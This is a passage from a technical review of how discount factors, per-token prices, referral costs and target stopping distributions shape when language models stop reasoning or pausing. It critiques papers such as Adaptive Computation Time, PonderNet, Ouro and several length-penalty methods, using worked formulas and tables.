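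A low discount factor worked well for the repetition penalty because it kept the penalty close to the repeated tokens, but it made performance worse when applied to the correctness reward. The model switched approaches more often, quickly abandoning any that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suggest that only a few tokens just before the answer received much of the reward, so training undervalued the intermediate steps that made the answer possible.

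Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for the whole response by $\gamma^K$, so every token shares the same discounted reward. In the PPO version that Yeo and colleagues use, a token's reward shrinks with its distance from the end of the response. With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a response of 4,000 tokens, a token 100 places before the end gets 90% of the reward, while the first token gets about 2%. Training then reinforces the final steps of a good solution much more than the early decisions that led to it. The failure that Yeo and colleagues observed may therefore come as much from how they applied the discount as from its strength.

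*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, which means they don't discount later rewards. It calls smaller values a largely unexplored way to control length.

*SHAPE* (2026) divides the reasoning into segments and uses a lower discount factor for longer ones, down to a fixed minimum. It includes a proof that a correct solution of any length still earns more than a wrong one, which is meant to stop the model from earning rewards with short wrong answers. But a plain discount already has this property when wrong answers earn nothing, and the property doesn't protect accuracy. In the three-policy example, every correct answer earned more than every wrong one, yet at $\gamma=0.90$ the least accurate policy had the highest expected reward.

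Agents carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as searches or calls to other software, and face the same choice with each action. *IterResearch* (2025) trained a research agent with a discount factor of 0.995 per step and found that its attempts became 5.7% shorter on average. With this discount, an answer that comes 39 steps later earns 82% of the reward.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a much stronger discount of 0.95 per turn, which reduces a reward 39 turns later to 14% of its value. Their agents worked on everyday tasks across several applications, such as changing an alarm and switching off the others. After each turn, the training system ran the task's acceptance checks and rewarded the agent for any progress. Discounting these rewards made the attempts shorter, but the agents failed more of the hard tasks. Undiscounted rewards gave better results at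 all three model sizes, from 4 to 35 billion parameters.

GiGPO, an existing method with a default discount of 0.95, did especially badly on the largest model. Trained with the same progress rewards, it completed 57% of the tasks in the main test, compared with 75% for ordinary GRPO and 79% for the undiscounted method that Ma and colleagues propose. They attribute GiGPO's poor results to its discount. The methods differ in other ways too, but tests of their own method with and without a discount are consistent with this explanation. Hard tasks often need many turns, so a strong discount on each turn leaves little reward for the early ones.

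## What changes when each step, token or referral has a price?

A discount removes a fixed share of the reward at each step, so waiting loses the least expected reward when the model is unlikely to succeed. A fixed per-step penalty subtracts the same amount whatever the model's chance of success. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty for the extra computation, as calibrated waiting requires. The same reasoning applies when a model can refer a case to a person. In practice, many length penalties reduce the reward only for correct answers, so they act like discounts. The usual training algorithm can also magnify a tiny penalty until it matters as much as correctness.

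### Waiting only when the gain exceeds the price

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and each step after the first costs $c$. If $V_i$ leaves out the costs the model has already incurred, then

$$V_i = (1-d_i)\,t_i + d_i\,(V_{i+1}-c) = t_i + d_i\,(V_{i+1}-t_i-c).$$

Training now pushes the model to wait only where the expected gain in accuracy exceeds $c$. For the earlier token whose chances of a correct answer were 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.86, the table shows the expected reward for answering at each step, minus the penalty for waiting.

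| Cost per step | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Best step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.850 | 0.860 | 4 |
| 0.005 | 0.500 | 0.795 | 0.840 | 0.845 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.500 | 0.780 | 0.810 | 0.800 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.560 | 2 |

With a penalty of 0.02 per step, fifty steps cancel the reward for one correct answer. At any of the three positive penalties, the model should answer the easy token from the same example immediately, because three more steps would raise its accuracy by only 0.003 in total.

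Good's theorem covered free evidence, but Good also considered computation that has a cost. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) credits him with proposing in 1968 that a chess program should choose what to analyse by how much the analysis would improve its move. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the modern definition, from work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision, assuming the agent continues optimally afterwards, minus the cost of all the computations involved. The agent stops when no computation has positive value.

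Hay and colleagues prove a limit on how long such an agent computes. Let $U_j$ be the utility of option $j$ and $N$ the number of computations, each costing $c$. For the best policy,

$$E[N] \le \frac{1}{c}\Big(E\big[\max_j U_j\big]-\max_j E[U_j]\Big).$$

The bracket is the value of perfect information, or how much better the agent would do if it knew every utility before choosing. The best policy must do at least as well as choosing immediately, even after subtracting what it spends, and its choice can't be better than one made with perfect information. Its average spending, $c\,E[N]$, therefore can't exceed this value.

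Suppose a model gives "mind" a probability of 0.6 and "keys" 0.4. Perfect information would raise its accuracy from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4, so it should take at most 20 further steps on average if each step carries a penalty of 0.02, and at most 400 if the penalty is 0.001. This limit grows without bound as the penalty approaches zero. The best number of steps can be far below the limit. For predicting a winning lottery number, the best number is zero under any positive penalty, because perfect information would be valuable but computation can't supply it.

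If each day of waiting has a price, there is also a best day to drink Pollock's EverBetter Wine. In the earlier example, where the chance of a correct answer rises from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on, a price of 0.01 per step makes it best to stop at step 9, with an accuracy of 0.9, while a price of 0.0001 moves the best stopping point to step 99, with an accuracy of 0.99.

The limit applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues show this with an example inspired by Abraham Wald's sequential test of 1945, in which an investigator compares two hypotheses by taking one observation at a time until the odds favour one strongly enough. In the example, an action succeeds either a third or two thirds of the time, with equal prior probability, and the alternative succeeds half the time. Each simulated success doubles the odds of the higher rate and each failure halves them. If the cost per simulation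 is suitably low, the best policy keeps simulating until successes and failures differ by two. From a tie, the next two simulations produce another tie with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, but either rate gives 2 × 1/3 × 2/3.) The policy takes 3.6 simulations on average, but the number has no upper limit. An optimal agent can therefore occasionally spend more on a decision than the decision is worth.

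Hay and colleagues also prove that a rule comparing only stopping now with stopping after one more step never continues when it should stop. It can stop too early, as it did in the earlier example with chances of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The rule stops at the right time when each step gains less than the one before.

### Handing the case to a person

A referral resembles a delay, except that someone else gives the answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the classic result, Chow's rule from 1970. A wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct one has a loss of 0, and declining to answer has a loss of $c$, which is below one half. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being correct, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$, so the model should decline whenever $p \le 1-c$. When $c = 0.2$, it should answer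 only if it is more than 80% sure. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) extends the rule to other measures of error, so that the model declines when its expected loss is at least $c$.

If referral is free, the threshold is 1, so the model should refer every case it is less than certain about. This result is more extreme than the one for free pauses because waiting gives an expected accuracy of only $V_{i+1}$, which may be no better than the model's present accuracy, while Chow's rule treats a referral as if it always produced the right answer. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) points out this assumption. If the person is right with probability $e$ and the reward counts the person's mistakes, the model should refer the case only when $e-c>p$. If referral is free and the person is right 90% of the time, the model should therefore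 refer only cases where its confidence is below 90%.

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, ran into a related problem in training. They added an "I don't know" token to several language models. Unlike the don't-know output in *Catch Your Breath*, it brings no further step. When the model's most probable token was wrong, they moved part of the training target from the correct token to the new one. The part they moved was

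$$\lambda = \Pi\left(1-\frac{\text{probability of the correct token}}{\text{highest probability of any token}}\right).$$

If the correct token has a probability of 0.1 and the most likely token has a probability of 0.4, then $\lambda$ is 0.75 when $\Pi=1$. With this loss and no safeguards, the models learned to put most of their probability on the new "I don't know" token every time. As safeguards, Cohen and colleagues set $\Pi$ to one half, so that the new token could never be a better prediction than the correct one, and penalised any probability on the new token when the model's prediction was correct.

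They attribute the collapse to the fragility of training, but the formula suggests a more specific cause. If "any token" includes the new "I don't know" token, then once that token has the highest probability, the model counts as wrong everywhere, and the target moves even further towards it.

With the safeguards, Mistral-7B still declined often. On PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, the original model answered every question and got 35.5% right. The trained model answered only about a quarter of the questions. It got 78.1% of those right, which was 20.5% of all the questions. Under Chow's costs, this is an improvement if declining costs less than about 0.8. On TriviaQA, the trained model declined about 28% of the questions without reducing its total number of correct answers.

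### Where a discount and a price disagree

Suppose one more step raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.050 to 0.056. With a discount factor of 0.90, a step is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance by more than 1/0.90, or about 1.111, and this one multiplies it by 1.12. If each step instead deducts 0.02 from the reward, this step is not worthwhile, because it adds only 0.006. A step that raises the chance from 0.90 to 0.95 is worthwhile under the deduction, because it adds 0.05, but not under discounting, because it multiplies the chance by only 1.056.

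Per-token prices and discounts also differ on questions the model will probably get wrong. Suppose 4,000 tokens of reasoning give the model a 30% chance of success and an immediate guess has none. At a price of 0.0001 per token, the reasoning costs 0.4, which is more than its expected reward of 0.3, so the model should give up. With a discount factor of 0.9999 per token instead, reasoning has an expected reward of 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.20, while giving up earns zero. A discount never makes giving up on such a question the better choice.

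Ayoub and colleagues nevertheless write that a small negative reward per step is "equivalent to discounting" in this setting. We can test this with two invented policies that are each right half the time.

| Policy | Length when right | Length when wrong | Reward with discount 0.9999 | Reward with cost 0.0001 on every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 1,000 | 0.495 | 0.445 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 0.490 | 0.485 |

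The discount favours policy A because it depends only on the length of correct responses, while the cost favours policy B because it applies to all tokens. Making both penalties smaller doesn't change this, since the policies are equally accurate and only length can break the tie.

The equivalence holds for small penalties if every response is correct or if the penalty applies only to correct responses. A small enough penalty on every token also ranks policies by accuracy first, but it then minimises the average length over all responses, which is closer to what the operator pays for.

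There is also an exact equivalence when a designer adds the cost to a logarithmic loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. For a model that always answers at step $i$, the Catch Your Breath loss with a geometric discount is

$$-\log\big(\gamma_0^{\,i-1}t_i\big) = -\log t_i + (i-1)\log\frac{1}{\gamma_0}.$$

Adding a fixed penalty of $\log(1/\gamma_0)$ per step to the log loss has the same effect as a discount. If a designer subtracts that penalty from expected accuracy instead, it acts as a price on each step.

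Charging for the computation spent on wrong answers has an advantage, because an operator pays for failed reasoning too. The model should stop quickly on a question it can never solve. But a model in training may later learn to solve many questions it can't solve yet. If the price leads it to give up on them, it produces fewer of the long attempts it could learn from.

### Adaptive Computation Time

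Researchers encountered the problem of free delays long before pause tokens existed. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Alex Graves (2016) let a network update its state several times before moving on to the next input, and called the extra computation pondering. He wrote that, without a limit, such a network keeps computing on each input for as long as it can, because this postpones the errors that come with making predictions.

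After each update, a halting unit outputs a number between 0 and 1. The network stops once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. Suppose they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The first two add up to 0.8 and the third takes the total past 0.99, so the network stops after three updates. Its output is a weighted average of the three results, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and the remaining 0.2.

The ponder cost is the number of updates plus this remainder, which is 3.2 here. Graves multiplied it by a time penalty $\tau$ and added it to the loss. Training reduces the remainder by raising the earlier halting numbers, because the number of updates changes in jumps and can't be reduced directly. If the first number rises to 0.5, the network stops after two updates and the ponder cost drops to 2.5.

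In one experiment, networks had to decide whether a list of up to 64 numbers held an odd number of ones. Without extra updates, their average error was almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra updates and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, it fell below 5%. When networks predicted ordinary text one character at a time, extra updates brought no large gain, but the networks used more of them where prediction was harder, such as at the spaces between words and the ends of sentences.

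Graves found the results very sensitive to the time penalty $\tau$ and saw no obvious way to choose it. He suggested a more principled method for cases where the costs of time and error can be measured in the same unit, such as money. *PonderNet* (2021) adds that the training signal from the time penalty reaches the network only through the last update, which biases training.

Graves also found that networks could get around a badly chosen penalty on computation. When he penalized the expected number of updates instead of the actual number, the networks gave the first update almost all the weight, which kept the expected number close to one. They then ran many more updates and made the numbers in the last result so large that it dominated the average despite its tiny weight.

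### Length penalties and token budgets

A common length penalty for reasoning models gives a response of $n$ tokens a reward of $1-cn$ if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) calls adding such a length reward one of the most straightforward remedies for excessive reasoning. Because wrong answers get 0 at any length, the penalty is a linear discount on the reward for a correct answer.

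A fixed penalty per token is equivalent to a random token budget. Suppose the training system draws a budget uniformly from 1 to 10,000 tokens and rewards a correct response only if it fits. A correct response of 2,000 tokens fits 80% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.8, the same as with a penalty of 0.0001 per token. The two are equivalent only if a response over budget earns nothing. If the model can instead answer when the budget runs out and still earn the full reward, the budget is just a deadline and gives the model little reason to answer sooner.

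Zhu and Li list several methods that train models with budgets, including L1, ThinkPrune, SelfBudgeter and BRPO. Peng and colleagues compared a version of ThinkPrune with a 4,000-token limit to both a linear penalty and their own method, DDCA. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on past competition problems and tested it on easy school problems (GSM8K) and hard competition problems (AIME 2025).

| Training | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
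|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 |
| Correctness only | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 |
| Linear length penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 |
| 4,000-token budget | 83.2% | 1,138 | 25.2% | 8,879 |
| DDCA | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 |

Peng and colleagues argue that a constant penalty is too strict on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. A linear penalty can be too strict. At 0.0001 per token, any correct response longer than 10,000 tokens earns less than a wrong one. If a group contains one correct response of 12,000 tokens and seven wrong ones, training discourages the correct one.

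The reported results show that the linear penalty lost more correct answers per token saved on GSM8K, the easier test, than on AIME. Compared with training for correctness only, it saved about 17,000 tokens for each correct answer lost on GSM8K and about 61,000 on AIME. On a second model, the figures were 12,000 and 47,000. The AIME figures are uncertain because the test is so small, but these results don't suggest that the penalty was too lenient on easy problems.

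Peng and colleagues also argue that wrong responses, which earn zero, lower the group's average and so cause training to over-penalise long correct ones. The arithmetic doesn't support this, because a lower average raises the reward of every correct response relative to that average, including the long ones. The earlier group had correct responses of 200, 900 and 4,000 tokens and one wrong response. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, the longest correct response earns 0.60, which is 0.02 below the group's average. Without the wrong response, it would be 0.23 below.

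DDCA also compares lengths only among correct responses and multiplies the length term by the share of correct responses. This multiplication reduces the pressure to shorten answers to hard problems, and may account for much of the improvement. Compared with training for correctness only, DDCA reduced the average number of tokens over four tests from 6,061 to 4,908 and raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.5%.

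Another approach penalises only the tokens that are likely to be wasted. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divided the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B into segments at points where the model was very uncertain about its next token. Removing the last segment saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 92.8% to 92.6%, a difference of one problem. Removing the last four segments saved 67.4% but lowered accuracy by 8.6%.

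They therefore reduce the advantage only for uncertain tokens in correct responses, and only past the length of the shortest correct response in the group. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, average length over four mathematics tests fell from 6,467 to 3,048 tokens, and accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%. An earlier method, Efficient Reason, cut length about as much, to 3,123 tokens, but its accuracy was only 62.9%. It too lost accuracy on the easy GSM8K problems, where responses shrank from 1,813 tokens to 324.

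### How a tiny penalty gains full strength

GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which also magnified very weak discounts, may help explain why penalties do so much damage on easy questions. Suppose a group has two correct responses, of 200 and 400 tokens, and each token costs $c$. Their rewards are $1-200c$ and $1-400c$. The average is $1-300c$ and the standard deviation is $100c$, so the advantages are

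$$\frac{100c}{100c}=+1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{-100c}{100c}=-1.$$

If two responses differ only in length, dividing their advantages by the standard deviation of their rewards cancels out the size of the price per token. A price of one thousandth produces the same advantages as a price of one billionth, although a price of zero produces none. One correct and one wrong response would also get these advantages, so training favours 200 tokens over 400 as strongly as it favours a correct answer over a wrong one. Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this weakens the effect only when the differences in reward are about as small as the constant.

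With $c=0.0001$, adding a third response that is wrong gives the two correct ones advantages of 0.73 and 0.69. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to about 0.04 because the difference in reward between right and wrong responses now accounts for most of the standard deviation.

This doesn't reliably shorten only the responses to easy questions, because a group of correct responses doesn't prove that a question is easy. If the model is right 80% of the time, all the responses in a group of four will be correct 41% of the time. Training then shortens responses at full strength, even though the model still fails the question one time in five. In groups of sixteen, this happens only 3% of the time.

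Dr. GRPO omits the division, so the gap between the two responses is $200c$ whether or not the group contains a wrong response. The price therefore again has the effect the designer intended.

### How much should a long correct answer earn?

*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a different target length for each problem. The training system records the shortest correct response the model has given to a problem, so the target becomes stricter whenever the model finds a shorter one. A correct response earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than this record, and a smaller reward if it is longer than that. Wrong responses earn nothing. *ExpThink* also divides each advantage by the number of correct responses in the group instead of by the standard deviation.

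They varied the reward for long correct responses on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Their default is 0.5.

| Reward for a long correct response | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
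| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| 0.5, dividing by the standard deviation | 35.4% | 8,696 | 77.4% | 1,870 |

A long correct response with a reward of 0 was worth no more than a wrong one, and the model learned to write very short responses that were mostly wrong. One lucky short solution can set a target that the model can't reliably meet.

Bian and colleagues prefer a setting of 0.5 over 0.7 and call the longer responses at 0.7 impractical under standard computing budgets. That judgement implies a limit on how many tokens a correct answer is worth. Moving from 0.5 to 0.7 takes about 36,000 extra tokens for each additional correct answer on MATH-500, and about 32,000 on AIME 2024. On both tests, 0.7 is the better setting if a correct answer is worth 100,000 tokens to the operator, and 0.5 is better if it is worth 10,000.

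The last row doesn't fully match the two-response example. Dividing by the standard deviation made responses 1.3 times as long on MATH-500 and 1.6 to 1.8 times as long on the other four tests. Accuracy rose on AIME 2024 but fell on MATH-500. Bian and colleagues explain that the standard deviation doesn't distinguish easy questions from hard ones. But dividing by the number of correct responses weakens the length pressure in groups where every response is correct, so on its own it should not make easy answers shorter. Their penalty also doesn't need magnifying, since a long correct response already loses half its reward. The cause of the difference remains unclear.

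With the default settings, Qwen3-8B used 77% fewer tokens on average across five mathematics tests, and its accuracy rose on all five. Some of that gain may come from the additional reinforcement learning itself. Bian and colleagues can't rule this out because they left an equal-computation comparison with DAPO, the algorithm they modified, to future work.

### Effort settings in released models

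Commercial developers have also released models that can vary how long they reason. Zhu and Li list eight, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron. Their list doesn't include the rewards used to train the models, so we can't tell from it whether the developers deducted reward for each token.

A setting that lets users choose the amount of reasoning could in principle let them choose the price per token. Someone asking for a quick summary might choose a high price, and someone checking a proof might choose a very low one. This would produce calibrated waiting only if the model responded to a lower price by reasoning longer on the questions where that helps. If the setting only raised the maximum length, or added the same amount of reasoning to every question, it would control total computation without helping the model decide where to use it.

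## Can a model be trained towards a chosen spread of stopping times?

Instead of discounting rewards or penalizing every step, a designer can set a target for how often the model should stop at each step, and add a term to the loss that penalizes departures from it. This keeps the model from always waiting. But the target mainly determines how many steps the model takes on average, and gives it little reason to take them where they help. When Galashov and colleagues added targets to their loss, their models predicted text worse. A target worked better for Ouro, the looped model, but its stopping improved further when its developers trained it on how much each extra pass had helped.

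### A target inside the loss

Let $\rho_i$ be the target probability of stopping at step $i$, and $s_i$ the model's own probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(s\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_i s_i\log(s_i/\rho_i)$, measures how far $s$ is from $\rho$ and is zero only when the two are equal.

Galashov and colleagues start from the loss of a model that stops exactly as the target prescribes, $-\log\sum_i\rho_i\gamma_i t_i$. The don't-know probabilities don't appear in this loss, so it can't train them. Multiplying and dividing each term by $s_i$ brings them in. Because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

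$$\log\sum_i \rho_i\gamma_i t_i = \log\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\rho_i\gamma_i t_i}{s_i} \;\ge\; \sum_i s_i\log(\gamma_i t_i) - D(s\,\|\,\rho).$$

The negative of the right-hand side is the loss of a variant called CYB-VA, for "variational approach". Its first term favours steps where the model is accurate, and its second keeps the stopping times near the target.

The two sides are equal when $\rho_i\gamma_i t_i/s_i$ is the same at every step, so the best stopping probabilities are

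$$s_i = \frac{\rho_i\gamma_i t_i}{\sum_j \rho_j\gamma_j t_j}.$$

The token discussed earlier had chances of a correct answer of 0.50, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.86 at its four steps. With no discount and a uniform target, which gives each step the same probability, the best stopping probabilities are these chances divided by their sum of 3.01, or about 0.17, 0.27, 0.28 and 0.29. The model's average accuracy is then 0.78, compared with 0.86 if it always waits for the last step, because about one answer in six comes at the first step, where the model is right only half the time.

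In this formula, $\rho_i$ and $\gamma_i$ appear only as a product, so applying a discount has the same effect as changing the target. A uniform target with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the same result as an undiscounted target proportional to 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Galashov and colleagues therefore left the discount out of their experiments with CYB-VA.

### Why the stopping times hardly varied

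The researchers fine-tuned Gemma1-2B with CYB-VA and three targets. The models followed the targets, but their perplexity was poor. The expected number of pauses also varied little from token to token, which they call a bad sign for a method meant to adapt.

The formula for the best stopping probabilities explains this result. On the easy token from the earlier examples, accuracy rose only from 0.970 to 0.973, so with a uniform target the model should stop at each step about a quarter of the time and take 2.50 steps on average. On the hard token, where waiting improves accuracy over a hundred times as much, it should take 2.69 steps on average, only about 0.2 more.

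Real differences are likely to be smaller still. The model chooses whether to stop without access to the correct token, so $t_i$ in the formula becomes $e^{-L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the expected cross-entropy loss at step $i$. On Gemma1-2B, three fixed pauses lowered the average cross-entropy by about 0.016 compared with no pauses. With a uniform target, a gain of that size makes the last step 1.6% more likely than the first. Some tokens gain far more than the average, but the last step becomes twice as likely as the first only when the gain reaches about 0.7.

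A smaller weight on the divergence would give accuracy more influence. Galashov and colleagues considered adding a weight but decided against it, because they found the method more elegant without one.

### A separate penalty

Their other variant, CYB-DP, keeps the original loss and adds a penalty with an adjustable strength $\alpha$:

$$\ell_{\text{CYB-DP}} = \ell + \alpha\,D(\rho\,\|\,s).$$

The divergence now runs from the target to the model, the reverse of the CYB-VA direction. In the CYB-VA direction, it is infinite if the model ever stops at a step with target probability zero. In the reversed direction, it stays finite, so a designer can rule out some steps entirely. For example, if the target is to always answer at step 4 and the model does so half the time, the reversed divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, while the CYB-VA divergence is infinite.

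Galashov and colleagues give a second reason, that the reversed form strongly penalises stopping at steps the target excludes. This seems to be a mistake. A step with $\rho_i=0$ adds nothing to the reversed sum, so stopping there is penalised only because it takes probability away from the other steps. The reversed form gives a large penalty when the model almost never stops at a step the target includes.

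Galashov and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.1 and 0.01, with three targets each. At 0.1, the stopping times came closer to those of CYB-VA. At 0.01, perplexity was better and nearly the same for all three targets, which suggests that the penalty had little influence. These models waited longer than models trained with the plain loss but didn't predict better. The researchers conclude that steering the model towards a target only made its performance worse.

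### Targets that favour early stops

*PonderNet* combined stopping probabilities with a target in 2021, for networks that repeat their computation. Its target was geometric, so stopping at each step was less likely than stopping at the one before by a constant factor. Zhu and colleagues chose a uniform target for Ouro and added $\beta D(s\,\|\,\rho)$ to the weighted average of losses described earlier.

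The two targets differ by a price on delay. If $\rho_i$ is proportional to $r^{\,i-1}$, then

$$D(s\,\|\,\rho) = -H(s) + (E[S]-1)\log\frac{1}{r} + \text{constant},$$

where $H(s)=-\sum_i s_i\log s_i$ is the entropy, which is larger when the stopping times are more spread out. A geometric target therefore subtracts a bonus for spread from the loss and adds a fixed price, $\beta\log(1/r)$, for each expected step of delay. With a uniform target, $r$ is 1 and the price disappears, leaving only the bonus.

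Zhu and colleagues wanted this neutrality so that the difficulty of the input would decide when Ouro stops, without any general preference for less computation. They feared a collapse to the last pass and relied on the entropy bonus to prevent it, but there is still no penalty for delay itself.

With a weight of $\beta$, the best stopping probabilities for a known correct token are proportional to $\rho_i t_i^{1/\beta}$. The table applies this formula to the hard and easy tokens. In the halving target, each step is half as likely as the one before. The last row shows a penalty subtracted directly from accuracy.

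| Method | Average steps, hard token | Accuracy, hard token | Average steps, easy token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform target, $\beta=1$ | 2.69 | 0.781 | 2.50 |
| Uniform target, $\beta=0.1$ | 3.21 | 0.843 | 2.51 |
| Uniform target, $\beta=0.05$ | 3.38 | 0.849 | 2.53 |
| Halving target, $\beta=0.1$ | 2.79 | 0.829 | 1.74 |
| Price of 0.02 per step | 3 | 0.850 | 1 |

Lowering $\beta$ makes the model answer the hard token later, but the easy token still takes about two and a half steps on average. The model's accuracy on the easy token is almost the same at every step, so the entropy bonus spreads its answers evenly across the steps. If $\beta$ fell to zero, the easy token would take all four steps. Only the methods that penalize extra steps make the model answer it early.

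Zhu and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05. They explain that the pull towards the uniform target conflicted with the goal of predicting text, and that a weaker pull left the model freer to find useful stopping times.

### Learning from the measured gain

After this training, Zhu and colleagues add a second stage in which they freeze the language model and train only the halting gate. They measure how much each pass lowered the loss on each token and convert the gain into a label between 0 and 1:

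$$I_t = \max(0,\,L_{t-1}-L_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50\,(I_t-0.005)}}.$$

Here $L_t$ is the token's cross-entropy loss after pass $t$. Training moves the gate's probability of continuing after pass $t$ towards the label $w_t$. The label is one half when the gain is 0.005, so this threshold acts like a penalty of 0.005 in loss for each pass.

On the hard token, the second pass lowers the loss by 0.47 and the third by 0.06, which gives labels of 1.00 and 0.94. On the easy token, each pass lowers the loss by about 0.001, and the labels are 0.45. The uniform target barely distinguished between these tokens, but the labels train the gate to continue on the hard one and lean towards stopping on the easy one.

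The labels have two weaknesses. First, a label can't fall below 0.44, because $I_t$ is never negative, so even a perfectly trained gate would often continue where more passes add nothing. This matters less in use, because the model stops once its accumulated probability of stopping reaches a threshold that the operator sets. Second, the label after pass $t$ depends on what that pass gained and not on what the next one will gain, and Zhu and colleagues call the signal greedy. With the earlier accuracies of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the gate learns to favour stopping after the second pass, before accuracy rises.

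On MMLU, with an average of 2.5 passes, the gate reached about 64% accuracy after the first training stage alone and 66% after the second. The smaller Ouro model scored 60.4% when it always used two passes and 66.7% when it always used three. Choosing between two and three passes at random, with equal probability, would therefore give 63.6% for the same average number of passes. On these rounded figures, the gate trained only with the uniform target did hardly better than random choice, and nearly all the benefit of choosing came from the second stage. An untrained rule that stops when a pass changes the model's vectors very little came within one or two percentage points of the fully trained gate.

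### What Ouro's extra passes achieved

Ouro comes in two sizes, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, and Zhu and colleagues trained it on 7.7 trillion tokens. When every token went through all four passes, the smaller model scored 78.9% on GSM8K and 67.4% on MMLU, compared with 72.9% and 73.2% for Alibaba's four-billion-parameter Qwen3. Early stopping therefore didn't contribute to Ouro's scores. Four passes use roughly four times the computation of one, so the results show what Ouro can do with few parameters but don't show that it uses less computation.

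Running the models for more passes than they had in training made them worse. With eight passes, the smaller model's MMLU score fell to 64.5%. A version of the larger model fine-tuned for reasoning fell from 76.4% to 39.3% on a set of olympiad problems. Beyond the trained number of passes, even a loss with no penalty for computation would favour stopping early.

### Stopping that saves computation

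A gate can choose an early answer without saving any computation. *CHASE* (Yu, Matsuo and colleagues, 2026) transferred Ouro's two-stage gate to looped versions of Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text from token to token. The gate chose which pass to take the answer from, but the model still ran all four. When Yu and colleagues skipped the later passes, the summaries for those passes lacked the skipped tokens, and the perplexity of a 370-million-parameter model rose from about 12 to nearly 600.

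Yu and colleagues fixed this by continuing to train the model with passes skipped. It then used 2.04 passes on average and reached a perplexity of 12.30, compared with 12.06 for a model that always used four passes and 12.72 for one without loops. The method did less well on a model with 140 million parameters, where perplexity was 16.45 with 2.15 passes, worse than the 15.80 without loops. They also report competitive scores on seven standard tests, but most of the scores are close to chance. Processing a single text was no faster than with all four passes, because tokens that stop early save time only when there is enough other work to fill the hardware. With 64 texts at once, the larger model read its input 1.8 times as fast.

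*AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains without a target distribution. Its model is also looped, usually with up to four passes. After each pass, a gate outputs a number between 0 and 1 that scales how much the pass changes the token's input to the next one. If the number falls below 0.0001, the token stops for good, and later passes reuse its stored vectors. The loss includes a penalty on the average of the lowest tenth of all gate values, which pushes gates that are already low towards zero. The prediction loss can push a gate back up where its update improves predictions. The penalty therefore roughly controls how much computation the model skips, while the prediction loss helps determine where it skips.

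Song and colleagues found that when this penalty is weak, training doesn't push the gates to stop early, and the model skips almost nothing. They call running every pass the safe strategy. This is close to what the argument about free delays predicts, but the Catch Your Breath model answered early.

They put the saving at about 10% of the computation, though their detailed results show 5% to 8%. At 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, perplexity matched that of the same design with a fixed four passes. It was slightly better at 70 million parameters and slightly worse at 410 million. On standard tests, which they ran at three sizes, average accuracy was 0.4 to 1.1 points lower at every size. Another of their experiments gives reason to doubt the saving, because a model with up to five passes, of which it skipped about 10%, had a loss of 2.729, while a model with a fixed four passes had a loss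 of 2.728 and used fewer passes.

Song and colleagues also imposed fixed schedules on the trained model at the same average computation. A uniform schedule and several geometric ones all gave a higher loss than the learned schedule. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the model spends computation on the right tokens. But the imposed schedules still stopped the tokens with the lowest gate values, so the comparison tests how many tokens should stop after each pass, not which ones. The learned schedule also had an advantage because the model had trained with it.

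## How can one tell whether a model waits only when waiting helps?

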